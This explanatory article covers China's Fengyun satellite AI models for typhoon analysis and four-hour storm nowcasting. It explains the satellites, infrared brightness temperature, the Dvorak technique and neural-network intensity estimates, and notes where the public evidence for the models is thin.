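# China's first Fengyun satellite AI models for typhoons and severe storms

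## What did China release, and what do the satellites see?

On October 29, 2026, the China Meteorological Administration (CMA), the country's national weather service, released two artificial intelligence (AI) models that use images from China's Fengyun ("wind and cloud") weather satellites. One writes a report on a typhoon every 15 minutes. The other predicts how storm clouds will develop over the next four hours. The CMA presented both at the 2026 Fengyun Satellite User Conference in Changsha, the capital of Hunan Province. According to *2026年风云卫星用户大会在长沙召开* (胡, 2026), the host was the National Satellite Meteorological Center (NSMC), the part of the CMA that runs the Fengyun satellites and processes their data.

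The first product, the Fengyun typhoon cloud imagery interpretation model (the typhoon model), takes in satellite images at several wavelengths and more than 20 products computed from satellite data. It writes an analysis of the storm's position, structure, intensity and likely evolution, alongside the supporting images. Each analysis takes up to 27 seconds to generate, according to Xinhua's *China unveils first Fengyun satellite AI models for extreme weather* (2026). The second product, the Fengyun severe convection nowcasting and warning model (the storm model), takes in the past two hours of images from Fengyun-4 (FY-4), China's current series of geostationary weather satellites. It predicts cloud images for the next four hours and marks the areas where severe storms may form.

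Nearly all the public information about the two products comes from the CMA. Two reports in Chinese science newspapers, 高's *风云气象卫星极端天气AI模型发布* (2026) and 科技日报's *首批风云气象卫星极端天气AI模型发布* (2026), share whole sentences, including the slogan that Fengyun is moving from "seeing the present clearly" to "predicting the future", so together they provide about as much evidence as one source. None of the coverage gives an accuracy figure for either model. The storm model is better documented, because China Daily's *AI models for extreme weather forecasts built* (2026) linked it to a study in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences*. An earlier version of that study, *Four-hour thunderstorm nowcasting using deep diffusion models of satellite* (Dai, Li and colleagues, 2024), describes a research system called DDMS (short for deep diffusion model for satellite data). DDMS is related to the released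 product, but nobody has shown publicly how closely.

### Storms, nowcasts and lead times

Convection is the rise of air that is warmer, and therefore lighter, than the air around it. If the air is moist, its water vapour condenses on the way up and releases heat, which keeps the air rising. On most summer days this produces a few harmless clouds. Severe convection means fast-growing thunderstorms that can bring downpours, hail or damaging wind, and sometimes flash floods. CGTN, a Chinese state broadcaster, quoted Wang Jingsong, the head of NSMC and a co-author of the DDMS study, on severe convection's "strong suddenness, rapid evolution and great destructive power".

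Nowcasting means forecasting for the next few hours, mainly from current observations. Lead time is the time between issuing a forecast and the moment it is for, so a forecast issued at 14:00 for a storm at 18:00 has a lead time of four hours. People in the storm's path get somewhat less warning than that, because it takes time for the satellite to scan, the computer to calculate, and a forecaster to decide whether to warn anyone. DDMS produces 16 images at 15-minute intervals, so the headline lead time of four hours applies only to the last image, while the first has a lead time of 15 minutes.

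The older way to forecast is numerical weather prediction, which solves the physical equations of the atmosphere on a computer. The program divides the air into a grid, fills in the current temperature, pressure, wind and moisture at each point, and calculates forward in small time steps. Dai and colleagues credit the method with good large-scale forecasts from several hours to days ahead, but say it has historically struggled with local nowcasting. A thunderstorm a few kilometres wide can fall between the points of a coarse grid, and it may be over before the computer has gathered the observations and finished its run. The gap is closing, and Dai and colleagues point to newer high-resolution systems that take in fresh observations quickly, including the American Warn-on-Forecast System.

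### What "first" covers

The CMA called the pair 首批, "the first batch", of Fengyun AI models for extreme weather, according to Xinhua's *首批风云气象卫星极端天气AI模型发布* (余, 2026). "First" here refers only to AI models for extreme weather that the CMA has issued under the Fengyun name. Han Bowei, an engineer at NSMC, told China Daily that the planned series will also cover rainstorms, sandstorms, heavy fog and cold waves.

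China already had AI weather models before the Fengyun models, including Pangu from the technology company Huawei, FuXi from Fudan University and Fengwu from the Shanghai AI Laboratory. These three learn from archives of past weather and forecast the state of the whole atmosphere for days ahead. Their grid cells are roughly 25 km wide, which is far too coarse for a single thunderstorm, but they are much better suited to typhoon tracks. Fengwu's developers reported useful global forecasts beyond ten days, according to Tuoi Tre News' *China bets on AI weather forecasting as extreme weather intensifies* (2026), a Reuters story from August. In the same story, Sun Zhi, chief technology officer of Techwind, the company behind Fengwu's industrial applications, said the model had predicted Typhoon Dolphin's landfall five days ahead to within 30 minutes and 30 km. Sun also conceded that AI models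 still trail conventional forecasts on a storm's intensity.

The CMA had already launched an AI product with Fengyun in its name in July 2026, the MAZU-FengYun Satellite AI Box. WMO's *CMA unveils MAZU-FengYun Satellite AI Box to boost global early warning capabilities* (2026) describes it as a package of hardware and software for receiving and processing satellite data. A year earlier, NSMC, Nanchang University and Huawei released Fengyu, a model for forecasting space weather, meaning disturbances from the Sun that disrupt satellites and radio signals. gmt8press' *The spatial weather chain AI forecasting model "Fengyu" is released* (2025) attributes that announcement to the CMA as well. The method behind the storm model, DDMS, also predates the October release. Dai and colleagues first described it in 2024.

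At the conference, NSMC also released data products from its two newest satellites, FY-3H and FY-4C, which officials expect to help with greenhouse gas detection, numerical weather prediction, ecological monitoring and space weather forecasting, according to Global Times' *China unveils AI models to assist Fengyun meteorological satellites* (2026). The conference also featured a platform for pilot testing Fengyun technology, the stage between a research prototype and routine service. The organisers introduced a team of 49 researchers from 12 institutions who are to bring more AI into Fengyun operations, 科技日报 reported. One of the institutions is the Harbin Institute of Technology in Shenzhen, where the DDMS study's lead authors work.

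### The satellites and their orbits

A geostationary satellite circles 35,786 km above the equator. One orbit at that height takes exactly as long as one turn of the Earth, so the satellite stays over the same spot. It sends a picture of the entire side of the Earth it faces every 15 minutes. A polar-orbiting satellite flies much lower, at about 836 km for most of the Fengyun-3 (FY-3) series, and passes near both poles while the Earth turns beneath it, covering the whole globe once every 12 hours. That is too infrequent to be much use for a thunderstorm that lasts an hour or two, so the storm model depends on the geostationary satellites.

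By December 2025 China had launched 23 Fengyun satellites. *风云气象卫星遥感业务应用现状及展望* (王, 朱 and colleagues, 2026) reports that eight of these were in service and two in testing, and Xinhua still gave a total of ten in orbit at the time of the October release. NSMC's status page covers eight newer-generation satellites: FY-4A, FY-4B and FY-4C in geostationary orbit, and FY-3D to FY-3H in lower orbits. An older geostationary satellite, FY-2H, was still working at 79°E in January 2026, according to WMO's *Satellite* database.

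Four of the five FY-3 satellites cross the equator at fixed local times in different parts of the day. FY-3E crosses at about 05:30, FY-3F at about 10:00, and FY-3D and FY-3H at 14:00. The fifth, FY-3G, flies at only 407 km on a tilted orbit that never reaches the poles, and it carries a radar that measures rain.

The three FY-4 satellites matter most for what follows.

| Satellite | Launch | Position | Channels on the imager | Role |
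|---|---|---|---|---|
| FY-4A | December 11, 2016 | 123.5°E since February 2025 | 14 | Main service ended March 2024 |
| FY-4B | June 3, 2021 | 105°E since March 2024 | 15 | In service |
| FY-4C | December 27, 2025 | 133°E | 19 | Successor to FY-4A |

FY-4C began in-orbit tests on January 6, 2026, and the CMA planned to put it into trial use during that year's main flood season, according to 环球网's *全球单星综合探测能力最强静止气象卫星风云四号C星发布首套观测图像* (2026). It was in use by August. Xinhua's *Chinese meteorological satellites track Typhoon Dolphin in coordinated observation* (2026) reports that FY-4C, far to the east, followed Typhoon Dolphin from its formation over the open ocean. As the storm neared the coast, FY-4B had the better angle and took images of the offshore waters every minute at a resolution of 250 m.

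The coverage of the release mentions only "Fengyun-4", without specifying which of the three satellites supplies data to the new models. This matters because Dai and colleagues trained and tested DDMS entirely on FY-4A, and NSMC's *FY-4A Satellite* page dates the end of that satellite's service to March 5, 2024. NSMC's status page still marks the satellite's instruments as operational, so "end of service" probably means the end of its main role. A model that runs every day in 2026 presumably uses data from one of the other two, which observe China from different angles and with different sets of channels.

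### The imager

All three satellites carry a version of the same camera, the Advanced Geostationary Radiation Imager, which records radiation in separate wavelength bands called channels. FY-4A's version has 14, which NSMC's *FY4A instrument* page divides into six for visible and near-infrared light, two for mid-wave infrared, two for water vapour and four for long-wave infrared. The visible channels show fog, cloud and vegetation much as the eye would see them, and they go dark at night. The mid-wave channels detect fires. The water vapour channels record radiation emitted by moisture in the air, which reveals air currents even where there is no cloud. The long-wave infrared channels measure heat from the ground and clouds, day and night.

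Each pixel in FY-4A's visible-light images covers 0.5 to 1 km of ground. In the long-wave infrared, a pixel covers 4 km, which is coarser than the 2 km of the American GOES-R satellites, according to NSMC's *Introduction of FY-4*. NSMC lists the same 4 km for FY-4B's infrared channels.

A full-disc image, which shows the whole face of the Earth visible to the satellite, takes 15 minutes. Mirrors sweep the view from east to west in strips and step from south to north, according to WMO's *Instrument* database, so the two ends of the image can be nearly 15 minutes apart. Smaller areas take less time. FY-4A covers a square of 1,000 by 1,000 km in one minute and the region around China in four to six. According to *China launches satellite to aid in early extreme weather detection* (Zhao, 2025), FY-4C needs five minutes for China and its surroundings and can image selected regions every minute.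 Dai and colleagues nevertheless chose one image every 15 minutes for DDMS, and the typhoon model produces its reports at the same interval.

### Brightness temperature

The most important channel for storms is in the long-wave infrared, at around 10.8 micrometres. It is the only one that Dai and colleagues used for DDMS. NSMC lists its main application as surface temperature. Cloudless air is nearly transparent at this wavelength, so on a clear day the radiation that reaches the satellite comes from the ground or the sea. Thick cloud blocks that radiation and emits its own, so over a storm the satellite measures the temperature of the cloud top.

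The measurement works because every object gives off infrared radiation, and a warm object gives off more than a cold one. Planck's law fixes exactly how much a perfect emitter sends out at each wavelength and temperature. Turned around, the law gives the temperature that a perfect emitter would need in order to send out the radiation that the satellite received. Meteorologists call the result the brightness temperature:

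T = (hc / λk) / ln(1 + 2hc² / λ⁵L)

Here L is the measured radiation (strictly, the radiance per unit of wavelength), λ is the wavelength, h is Planck's constant, c is the speed of light and k is Boltzmann's constant. At 10.8 micrometres, the first bracket is about 1,332 kelvin (K). The kelvin scale starts at absolute zero, and water freezes at about 273 K. By this formula, ground at 300 K sends out nearly seven times as much radiation in this channel as a cloud top at 210 K.

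Storm clouds look cold on infrared images because they are tall, and air in the lower atmosphere cools by about 6.5 K per kilometre of height on average. If the ground is at 300 K (27°C) on a summer afternoon, the top of a fair-weather cloud at 2 km is about 287 K, so close to the ground's temperature that the cloud is barely visible. A thunderstorm top at 14 km is about 209 K (−64°C) and stands out as a patch some 90 K colder than the land around it.

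This explains why NSMC has picked out storms by counting a pixel in the 10.8-micrometre channel as convective cloud if its brightness temperature is below 210 K. If the ground is warm and air cools with height at the average rate, a cloud gets that cold only near a height of 14 km, and it usually takes a powerful updraught to lift so much moisture so high. NSMC's *Advanced Geostationary Radiation Imager (AGRI)* page lists the instrument's infrared readings as accurate to about 1 K on FY-4A and 0.7 K on FY-4B, which is easily precise enough for this purpose.

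Dai and colleagues, who got the threshold from NSMC and worked with its experts, call the method simple but not very robust. The threshold is based on meteorologists' experience, and the same value has to serve for every season and latitude. A young storm with its top at 6 km still measures about 261 K, so the method classes it as harmless, though it may be the dangerous one an hour later. The method can also flag a storm that is already over, because the ice cloud that spreads out from the top of a thunderstorm can stay very cold after the storm below has dissipated.

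Small storm clouds can also be misread. Dai and colleagues and the NSMC experts estimate that the important convective clouds are 2 km to 200 km across, with a few reaching 300 km. A cloud 2 km wide fills only a quarter of a 4 km pixel. If its top were at 210 K and the rest of the pixel were bare ground at 300 K, the satellite would measure their combined radiation as about 285 K, the same as for a low, harmless cloud.

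The experts who marked storms by hand looked at more than a single temperature. If the brightness temperature keeps falling from one image to the next, the cloud top is rising and convection is likely. A drop over a very large cloud system usually has another cause, such as the arrival of cold air. The experts also looked for cloud tops that seem to bubble upwards in visible light, and they checked their marks against radar. Their labels were used to train a neural network that replaces the 210 K rule in DDMS.

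### What radar sees and satellites miss

Weather radar on the ground sends out pulses of radio waves and measures the echoes from raindrops and hailstones, so it detects what is falling or about to fall. A cloud that is still growing holds droplets too small to return much of an echo to an ordinary weather radar, but a satellite can already detect its top rising and cooling. Dai and colleagues cite earlier studies in which the latest geostationary satellites detected thunderstorms at the start of their growth before radar did.

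The satellite's other advantage is coverage. A radar beam travels in a nearly straight line while the Earth curves away beneath it, so it passes above the weather a few hundred kilometres away. Mountains block it altogether. There are no stations out at sea or across much of Asia's thinly settled land. A geostationary satellite observes all of these places around the clock. Dai and colleagues ran DDMS over about 20 million square kilometres, roughly twice the size of China.

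The satellite's 10.8-micrometre channel shows that a cloud is high and cold, but not what is happening below the cloud top, such as how hard it is raining, whether there is hail, or how strong the wind is at the ground. Two clouds with the same brightness temperature can bring very different weather. Sheets of high ice cloud can also hide new storms growing below them.

Other instruments in the fleet fill some of these gaps. Microwaves pass through cloud, and several FY-3 satellites carry microwave instruments that measure temperature, humidity and rain inside a storm. But the antenna needed to pick out small features grows with distance from the target, and a geostationary satellite is about 43 times as high as a typical FY-3. The microwave instruments therefore fly in low orbit, and they are usually somewhere else when a storm breaks out. The lightning imager on FY-4C is more promising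 for short-term warnings because it observes continuously, and flashes are a sign that a cloud is active as well as cold. Zhao (2026), in *China releases images from Fengyun 4C satellite*, reported that it had tracked lightning in severe storms during testing. It is not public whether the released storm model uses microwave or lightning data. Dai and colleagues used only one infrared channel in DDMS, and they recommend combining satellite and radar data as a next step.

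Han told China Daily that, with the storm model, NSMC can tell four hours ahead whether severe convection will break out, how it will develop and how strong it will be. Xinhua more carefully reported that the model predicts the evolution of cloud images and identifies "potential severe convection areas". This is much closer to what infrared images can support. A forecaster can use a forecast of cold cloud tops to see where to expect severe weather, but needs radar, rain gauges or their own judgement to predict hail or a flash flood in a particular valley.

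## How can a typhoon's strength be read from satellite images?

The strength of a typhoon is the speed of its fastest sustained wind near the surface. American forecasters average that wind over one minute at a height of 10 m, and some other weather services use longer periods. A satellite camera cannot measure this wind directly because the strongest winds blow underneath thick cloud, so forecasters infer it from the shape and temperature of the cloud. The CMA's typhoon model automates this inference and also describes how the storm will probably evolve, which is a harder problem.

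Measuring a typhoon's winds directly usually takes an aircraft, whose crew flies into the storm and drops instruments that measure the wind to within 1 or 2 m/s as they fall. Such flights are routine only over the North Atlantic and the eastern Pacific, according to *Global Kilometre-Scale Tropical Cyclone Inner-Core Vector Winds from Sparse Scalar CYGNSS Observations* (Han, Li and colleagues, 2026). The western North Pacific, where typhoons form, has essentially none. (Typhoons and hurricanes are both tropical cyclones, named differently by region.) Even in the North Atlantic, only about 30% of estimates of a storm's wind and size use measurements from inside it, according to *Tropical Cyclone Wind Field Diagnosis with Image-to-Image Models* (Ollier, Nolan and colleagues, 2026). Nearly everywhere else, forecasters depend on infrared images from geostationary satellites.

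### The Dvorak technique

Vernon Dvorak developed the standard method at the US National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration (NOAA) in the 1970s and published a revised version in 1984. It relies on the tendency of tropical cyclones of similar strength to look alike from above, and does not measure wind or pressure. In *IR/Dvorak*, a set of training slides for forecasters, Hagen and Beven (2024) call the correlation between appearance and strength imperfect and stress that the method is statistical.

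The analyst first finds the centre of the storm, as close to the surface as the clouds allow. Every later measurement depends on this position. It is easy to find if the storm has an eye, but can be hard to find in a weak storm, especially at night.

Next the analyst classifies the cloud pattern. Young storms often have a curved band of thunderstorms, and the analyst lays a spiral template over the image to measure how far the band wraps around the centre. A band that covers 0.6 to 0.75 of a full turn scores 3.0, and one that slightly overlaps itself scores 4.0. If winds higher up have pushed the thunderstorms to one side, the analyst measures the distance from the exposed centre to the edge of the dense cloud. In a stronger storm, a smooth shield of high ice cloud called the central dense overcast usually covers the centre, and an eye may then open in it.

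For a storm with an eye, the score depends largely on the temperatures of the eye and the cloud tops around it. The eye has little high cloud, so it appears warm in the infrared image. The eyewall around it is a ring of tall thunderstorms with very cold tops. The colder the ring and the warmer the eye, the stronger the storm tends to be. Analysts view the image in a fixed scale of greys, where each shade represents a range of brightness temperatures, and look for the coldest shade that surrounds the eye without a gap. The ring of that shade must also have a minimum width, which the technique gives in degrees of latitude (one degree is about 111 km).

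| Coldest unbroken ring | Minimum width | Eye number |
|---|---|---|
| Cold medium grey | 0.5° | 6.5 |
| White | 0.5° | 6.0 |
| Black | 0.5° | 5.5 |
| Light grey | 0.4° | 5.0 |
| Medium grey | 0.4° | 4.5 |
| Dark grey | 0.3° | 4.5 |
| Off-white | 0.3° | 4.0 |

The temperature of the eye then raises or lowers this number by up to one point, and spiral bands outside the ring can add a little more. The result is a T-number, on a scale from 1 to 8 in half-point steps.

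A single image can mislead because thunderstorms grow and shrink over the course of a day, so the analyst also looks at the image from 24 hours earlier. A storm normally changes by one point a day, so one that was at 6.0 yesterday and is developing at the usual rate should be at about 7.0 today. The analyst uses the number from the image if the cloud pattern is clear, and otherwise uses the expected value or a comparison with standard drawings. Further rules limit the change for strong storms to one point in six hours and 1.5 points in twelve.

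The last figure is the current intensity (CI) number, which equals the T-number while a storm is growing. Winds die down more slowly than the cloud falls apart, so for a weakening storm the analyst keeps the highest T-number of the past 12 hours, up to a maximum of one point above the present one. A standard table converts the CI number to wind and pressure. These are some of its values for the western North Pacific (a knot, kt, is 1.852 km/h or about 0.51 m/s):

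| CI number | Wind (kt) | Wind (km/h) | Central pressure (hPa) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.5 | 35 | 65 | 997 |
| 4.0 | 65 | 120 | 976 |
| 4.5 | 77 | 143 | 966 |
| 5.0 | 90 | 167 | 954 |
| 6.0 | 115 | 213 | 927 |
| 7.0 | 140 | 259 | 898 |
| 8.0 | 170 | 315 | 858 |

Suppose a typhoon has a white ring more than 0.5° wide, which means cloud tops of about −70 to −75°C. The eye number is 6.0. The eye is clear and warmer than 9°C, so the analyst adds 1.0. There are no outer bands to count, which makes the T-number 7.0. Yesterday's was 6.0 and the storm is still developing, so the result passes the checks, and the table gives a wind of 140 kt and a central pressure of 898 hPa. If a patch of cloud at about −60°C, a few tens of kilometres across, had filled the eye, the adjustment would have been zero and the estimated wind 25 kt lower, at 115 kt.

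Trained analysts can rate the same storm differently. On October 25, 2025, one American office rated Hurricane Melissa at T5.0 (90 kt) and another at T4.5 (77 kt), according to Penn State's *The Dvorak Technique*. The National Hurricane Center settled on 80 kt after weighing these ratings against lower computer estimates. NOAA warns that a hurricane with a CI number of 4.5, nominally 77 kt, could have winds from 60 to 90 kt, and that larger errors are possible. Very fast changes do not fit the technique's rules. In 2005, Hurricane Wilma went from 75 to 150 kt in about 12 hours, a rise of nearly three points on the scale.

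### The automated version

Dvorak's 1984 paper already included a computer version that needed only two temperatures. Zehr's *The Objective Dvorak Technique* describes them as those of the warmest pixel in the eye and the warmest pixel on a circle of 55 km radius around it. The pixel on the circle serves the same purpose as the unbroken ring, since any gap in the cold cloud shows up as a warm spot. The ring's temperature affects the estimate much more than the eye's. If the ring cools by 11 degrees, from −64 to −75°C, the estimate rises by a full T-number, while the eye would have to warm by 60 degrees to have the same effect.

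The Advanced Dvorak Technique (ADT) carries out the whole procedure without an analyst, typically every 30 minutes. It comes from the Cooperative Institute for Meteorological Satellite Studies (CIMSS) at the University of Wisconsin–Madison. Olander, Wimmers and colleagues (2021), in *Investigation of Machine Learning Using Satellite-Based Advanced Dvorak Technique Analysis Parameters*, explain that the program scores the area within 24 km of the centre for signs of an eye, and the area from 24 to 136 km for its cloud pattern. For curved bands and sheared storms it keeps Dvorak's own measurements. For eyes and overcasts it replaces the tables with equations fitted to past storms. Griffin, Olander and colleagues, in *An overview of UW-CIMSS Tropical Cyclone Products*, give the equation for Atlantic storms with an eye:

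T-number = 1.10 − 0.070 × T_cloud + 0.011 × ΔT − 0.015 × Sym

T_cloud is the temperature of the surrounding cloud in °C, ΔT is how much warmer the eye is, and Sym measures how uneven the cloud is. A perfectly even ring at −72°C around an eye at 12°C gives 1.10 + 5.04 + 0.92, or about 7.1, close to the 7.0 from the tables. The program then applies Dvorak's limits on how much the estimate can change and averages the result over three hours.

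Olander and colleagues consider the ADT about as accurate as a human analyst. In 57,617 estimates from 2019 to 2021, its mean absolute error (the average size of a miss) was 8.0 kt, according to CIMSS's *AI-enhanced ADT (AiDT)*. Its root-mean-square error, which gives large misses more weight, was 10.7 kt. Its errors in the western Pacific were nearly the same.

These errors are differences from the "best track", the record that a warning centre compiles after a storm from all the evidence. In the western Pacific most of that evidence is satellite imagery, much of it interpreted with the Dvorak technique. A low error in this region therefore partly means that the program's estimates match those of people who looked at the same clouds. Aircraft data can also be wrong, and CIMSS cites comparisons in which a standard airborne instrument read about 13 kt too high in winds of 140 kt.

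The ADT is least accurate when the overcast hides a forming eye, because the cloud-top temperatures are then almost uniform. It also has trouble with very small eyes. Super Typhoon Chanthu's eye was easy to see in visible light but blurred in the infrared, and this blurring makes a storm look weaker than it is. FY-4's infrared pixels are 4 km wide, so an eye 10 km across spans only two or three of them.

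### The warm core

A typhoon's clouds and winds are physically linked through its warm core, the middle and upper part of the storm's centre, where the air is warmer than the surrounding air at the same height. Condensation heats the moist air rising in the eyewall, while air sinking in the eye warms as it is compressed.

Surface pressure is essentially the weight of the air overhead. Warm air is less dense than cold air, so a warm column up to a given height weighs less. For a column of height z and mean temperature T, with pressure p_top at its upper end,

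p_surface = p_top × exp(gz / RT)

where g is the acceleration due to gravity and R is the gas constant for dry air, 287 joules per kilogram per kelvin. Take a column 16.6 km high with a pressure of 100 hPa at the top. At a mean temperature of 245 K, the surface pressure is 1,013 hPa. If the column warms by 5 K it falls to 968 hPa, and after another 5 K to 925 hPa. In Dvorak's table for the western Pacific, these two pressures go with winds of roughly 77 and 115 kt.

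The wind comes from the difference in pressure between the centre and its surroundings. Air flows towards the low pressure, the Earth's rotation deflects it, and it circles faster as it gets closer in. Near the eyewall the inward push of the pressure roughly balances the centrifugal force:

v² / r = (1 / ρ) × (dp / dr)

Here v is the wind speed, r the distance from the centre, ρ the air density and dp/dr the rate at which pressure rises outwards. If pressure rises by 1 hPa per kilometre 30 km from the centre, the wind there is about 51 m/s, or 99 kt. Wind speed depends more on how steeply the pressure changes than on the central pressure, so a small typhoon can have stronger winds than a large one with the same central pressure.

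The overcast blocks infrared radiation from the warm core, but microwaves mostly pass through cloud. Oxygen emits microwaves at around 55 GHz, and because it makes up a nearly constant share of the air, the strength of the emission depends on temperature. Oxygen also absorbs microwaves, and the more strongly it absorbs a frequency, the higher up the radiation that reaches the satellite comes from. A microwave sounder can therefore obtain temperatures at several heights by measuring several frequencies. Velden, Knaff and colleagues, in *Recent Innovations in Satellite-Based Applications and their Impacts on Tropical Cyclone Analyses*, show the warm core of Super Typhoon Mawar in American satellite measurements from May 2023. They also cite good pressure estimates from China's FY-3C, which used another oxygen frequency, 118 GHz.

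Sounders fly in low orbit, so they leave long gaps between passes over a storm. Griffin and colleagues say that microwave images can also take one to three hours to arrive, while an estimate from infrared images alone is ready in about 30 minutes. NASA's TROPICS mission aimed to shorten the gaps between passes with a group of small, cheap satellites, completed in 2023.

Dauvilliers and Monteleoni (2026), in *MotifGen*, tried to fill the gaps with a neural network. They trained it on infrared images and images from 11 microwave instruments, hiding one image at a time and having the network reconstruct it from others taken at different times and places. Including infrared images improved the results, and the reconstructions had realistically fine detail. The reconstructions are still estimates, and may miss a change that happened between two satellite passes.

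### What neural networks add

The simplest neural network in use for this task is AiDT, the AI-enhanced version of the ADT. It estimates wind speed from 26 numbers that the ADT has already computed, rather than from the image itself. It has a single layer of 32 artificial neurons and 897 adjustable parameters. Olander and colleagues found that it cut the root-mean-square error for 2017 storms from 11.0 to 7.7 kt.

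A new version, AiDTV2, also uses the ADT's measurements from 6 and 12 hours earlier, which brings the number of inputs to 78. CIMSS trained it on 245,603 records and tested it on 36,858 from 2024 and 2025. Its mean absolute error was 6.6 kt, compared with 7.4 kt for the original AiDT on the same storms. Larger networks tended to overfit, learning quirks of the training data that did not carry over to new storms.

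The older images help because a storm's winds change later than its clouds. CIMSS took 357 cases where the storm had an eye and AiDT's estimate was off by at least 20 kt, and checked what another network, D-PRINT, relied on. The infrared image from 12 hours earlier raised D-PRINT's estimate by an average of 16 kt, and the current image raised it by 13 kt.

D-PRINT is a convolutional neural network that works directly on an image's pixels, scanning them with small filters to detect edges, rings and larger patterns. CIMSS's *D-PRINT* guide lists it as the most accurate of the compared methods in the western North Pacific, though not in every ocean. Adding microwave images improves the estimates further. *Estimating Current Tropical Cyclone Intensity from 183-GHz Microwave Satellite Observations* (2025) describes a related network, D-MINT183, which adds images at a microwave frequency sensitive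 to water vapour. Its estimates were better than D-PRINT's for several types of satellite, including TROPICS.

*Estimating tropical cyclone intensity based on deep learning and satellite imagery* (Chen and Tan, 2026) describes a network that uses five Fengyun cloud products, including cloud-top temperature, estimated rainfall and a humidity profile. It is trained to capture how tightly the storm rotates and how scattered its cloud is. For the western North Pacific, Chen and Tan report a mean absolute error of 3.71 m/s (7.2 kt) and a root-mean-square error of 5.05 m/s (9.8 kt). The mean absolute error is in the same range as AiDT's, although they call it exceptionally low. The storms and reference data differ, so these errors can't be used to rank the two methods.

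Good estimates matter most for the strongest storms, but all these networks learn mostly from ordinary ones. In the 2017 test, only 239 of 18,672 records had winds of about 137 kt or more. For those records, AiDT's estimates were 10 kt too low on average, and their mean absolute error was no smaller than the ADT's.

### How far the winds reach

People on the coast need to know how far dangerous winds extend from a storm's centre, as well as the maximum wind speed. Ollier and colleagues trained two networks to generate the whole wind field from one infrared image. Each network has a generator, which produces the wind field, and a discriminator, which is trained to distinguish generated fields from those in the training data. The generator is trained to produce fields that the discriminator can't distinguish. They trained one network on 3,323 image pairs from 24 computer simulations of hurricanes,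 and the other on real satellite images of 54 Atlantic storms, paired with wind fields calculated by formula from best-track data.

The second network located the ring of strongest winds with a mean error of 10 nautical miles (19 km) and the outer limit of 34 kt winds with an error of 26 nautical miles (48 km). Earlier networks that estimate only such distances had smaller errors for the outer limit, at 17 to 19 nautical miles. In a more independent check against wind maps from satellite radar, the root-mean-square error was 12.1 kt across 28 scenes from five storms. The networks need the storm's maximum wind as an input, so they depend on a Dvorak-style estimate and do not replace it. Neither network was trained on Pacific typhoons.

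Han and colleagues, several of them from the CMA's Shanghai Typhoon Institute, instead used data from the American CYGNSS satellites. These pick up GPS signals reflected off the sea, and the roughness of the surface gives the wind speed even in heavy rain. The measurements are sparse and don't include wind direction, so the team trained a diffusion model (a network that turns random noise step by step into realistic data) on simulated hurricanes. They guided its output with the CYGNSS readings and three rules about how air moves in a typhoon. The model produced wind maps at a resolution of 1.5 km for 249 storms worldwide. Compared with airborne radar, its error was 7.5 m/s over 47 cases, and 6.9 m/s in the 23 with enough satellite readings. CYGNSS itself is least accurate in the strongest winds, with errors of 8 to 13 m/s.

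### Present strength and future strength

The methods described so far estimate a storm's current strength from indirect evidence in the images. Its strength tomorrow also depends on things that a cloud image shows poorly or not at all, such as heat stored in the upper ocean, dry air nearby, and changes in wind with height that could tilt the storm and break it up. Cloud cover also often hides important changes inside the storm from infrared cameras. In an eyewall replacement cycle, for example, a second ring of thunderstorms forms around the first and cuts off its supply of warm, moist air, and the storm usually weakens for a while.

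In tests of AiDTV2, the forecast error roughly doubled each time the lead time doubled. CIMSS extended the model to predict the wind 3, 6 and 12 hours ahead, and compared it with persistence, the assumption that nothing will change. The first attempt did worse than persistence. When the network had to predict only the change from the current wind, its mean absolute errors were 1.9, 3.8 and 7.2 kt, about 14% better than persistence at each step. These figures appear to assume that the current wind is known exactly, because the network's estimate of the current wind is off by 6.6 kt on average. In practice, both errors would affect a forecast.

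Global AI weather models are not much help with typhoon intensity. Kieu, Luong and Nguyen (2025) argue in *NWP-based deep learning for tropical cyclone intensity prediction* that intensity involves scales of space and time that these models cannot capture. One reason is that most of them learn from ERA5, a European reconstruction of past weather whose coarse grid smooths away the eyewall. Han and colleagues cite a finding that peak winds in ERA5 average only about 61% of best-track values. A model trained on ERA5 will therefore tend to forecast typhoons that are too weak, even if it gets the track right.

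Rapid intensification is the hardest case. Feng defines it in *Chinese AI improves forecasts as Hong Kong braces for super typhoons* as a rise in maximum sustained wind of 15 m/s within 24 hours, or 10 m/s within 12. A storm that has just reached typhoon strength one evening can be a severe typhoon by the next, when it may be too late to evacuate a coast. Rapid intensification is also rare, so networks have few examples to learn from.

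CIMSS also has a model, AI-RI, that estimates the probability of rapid intensification. It averages the outputs of five networks, using a current infrared image, the differences between successive images, and data on the storm's surroundings. Griffin and colleagues report that in real-time use in the North Atlantic in 2023, it beat two established forecasting aids for four definitions of rapid intensification. In the eastern North Pacific, it did worse than both. Success in one ocean is therefore weak evidence of success in another, and neither result is much evidence of how well AI-RI would work on typhoons.

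In June 2026 Feng reported that a Chinese system for predicting rapid intensification had been deployed at the Hong Kong Observatory and mainland China's National Meteorological Centre about three weeks earlier. Li Qinglan, a professor at the Shenzhen Institutes of Advanced Technology who leads the project, argued that conventional weather models cannot accurately reproduce how a typhoon's strength evolves, and that older statistical methods miss its non-linear changes. The system had by then provided real-time updates on Typhoon Jangmi, which struck Japan on June 3. A single typhoon is not enough to support the article's claim that the system can solve the problem. It will probably take several seasons to learn how often it predicts rapid intensification in time and how often it raises a false alarm.

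## How does the typhoon model write its report, and can the text be trusted?

The typhoon model turns satellite estimates of this kind into prose for forecasters. Han Bowei of NSMC told China Daily that the Fengyun satellites produce so much data that forecasters struggle to extract the key information quickly. The CMA has disclosed the model's inputs, outputs and processing time, but very little about how it produces the outputs from the inputs.

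The CMA has not listed the more than 20 satellite products the model uses alongside the images. 高 calls them 实况 products, meaning they describe current conditions, not forecasts. According to Xinhua, AI algorithms and a large language model (a neural network trained on text to generate text) process this material. Xinhua calls the algorithms 自主可控, roughly "independent and controllable", which in China usually means a technology does not depend on foreign suppliers.

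The model produces a standardised text with images. China Daily says this covers the typhoon's location, intensity, thermal structure (where the air in the storm is warm or cold) and dynamic structure (how the air moves), wind and rainfall impacts, and likely evolution. The CMA says the model covers seven types of typhoon feature but does not name them in any of the coverage. They may be the items on China Daily's list, which come to seven if thermal and dynamic structure are counted separately, and wind and rainfall are too.

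The model writes a new report every 15 minutes, or 96 a day for each storm. 吴 (2026), in *首批风云卫星极端天气AI模型发布 台风“体检报告”27秒生成*, likened the report to one from a medical check-up. The 27 seconds in the title appear to cover only writing the text. Before that, the satellite has to finish its scan and other software has to compute the products.

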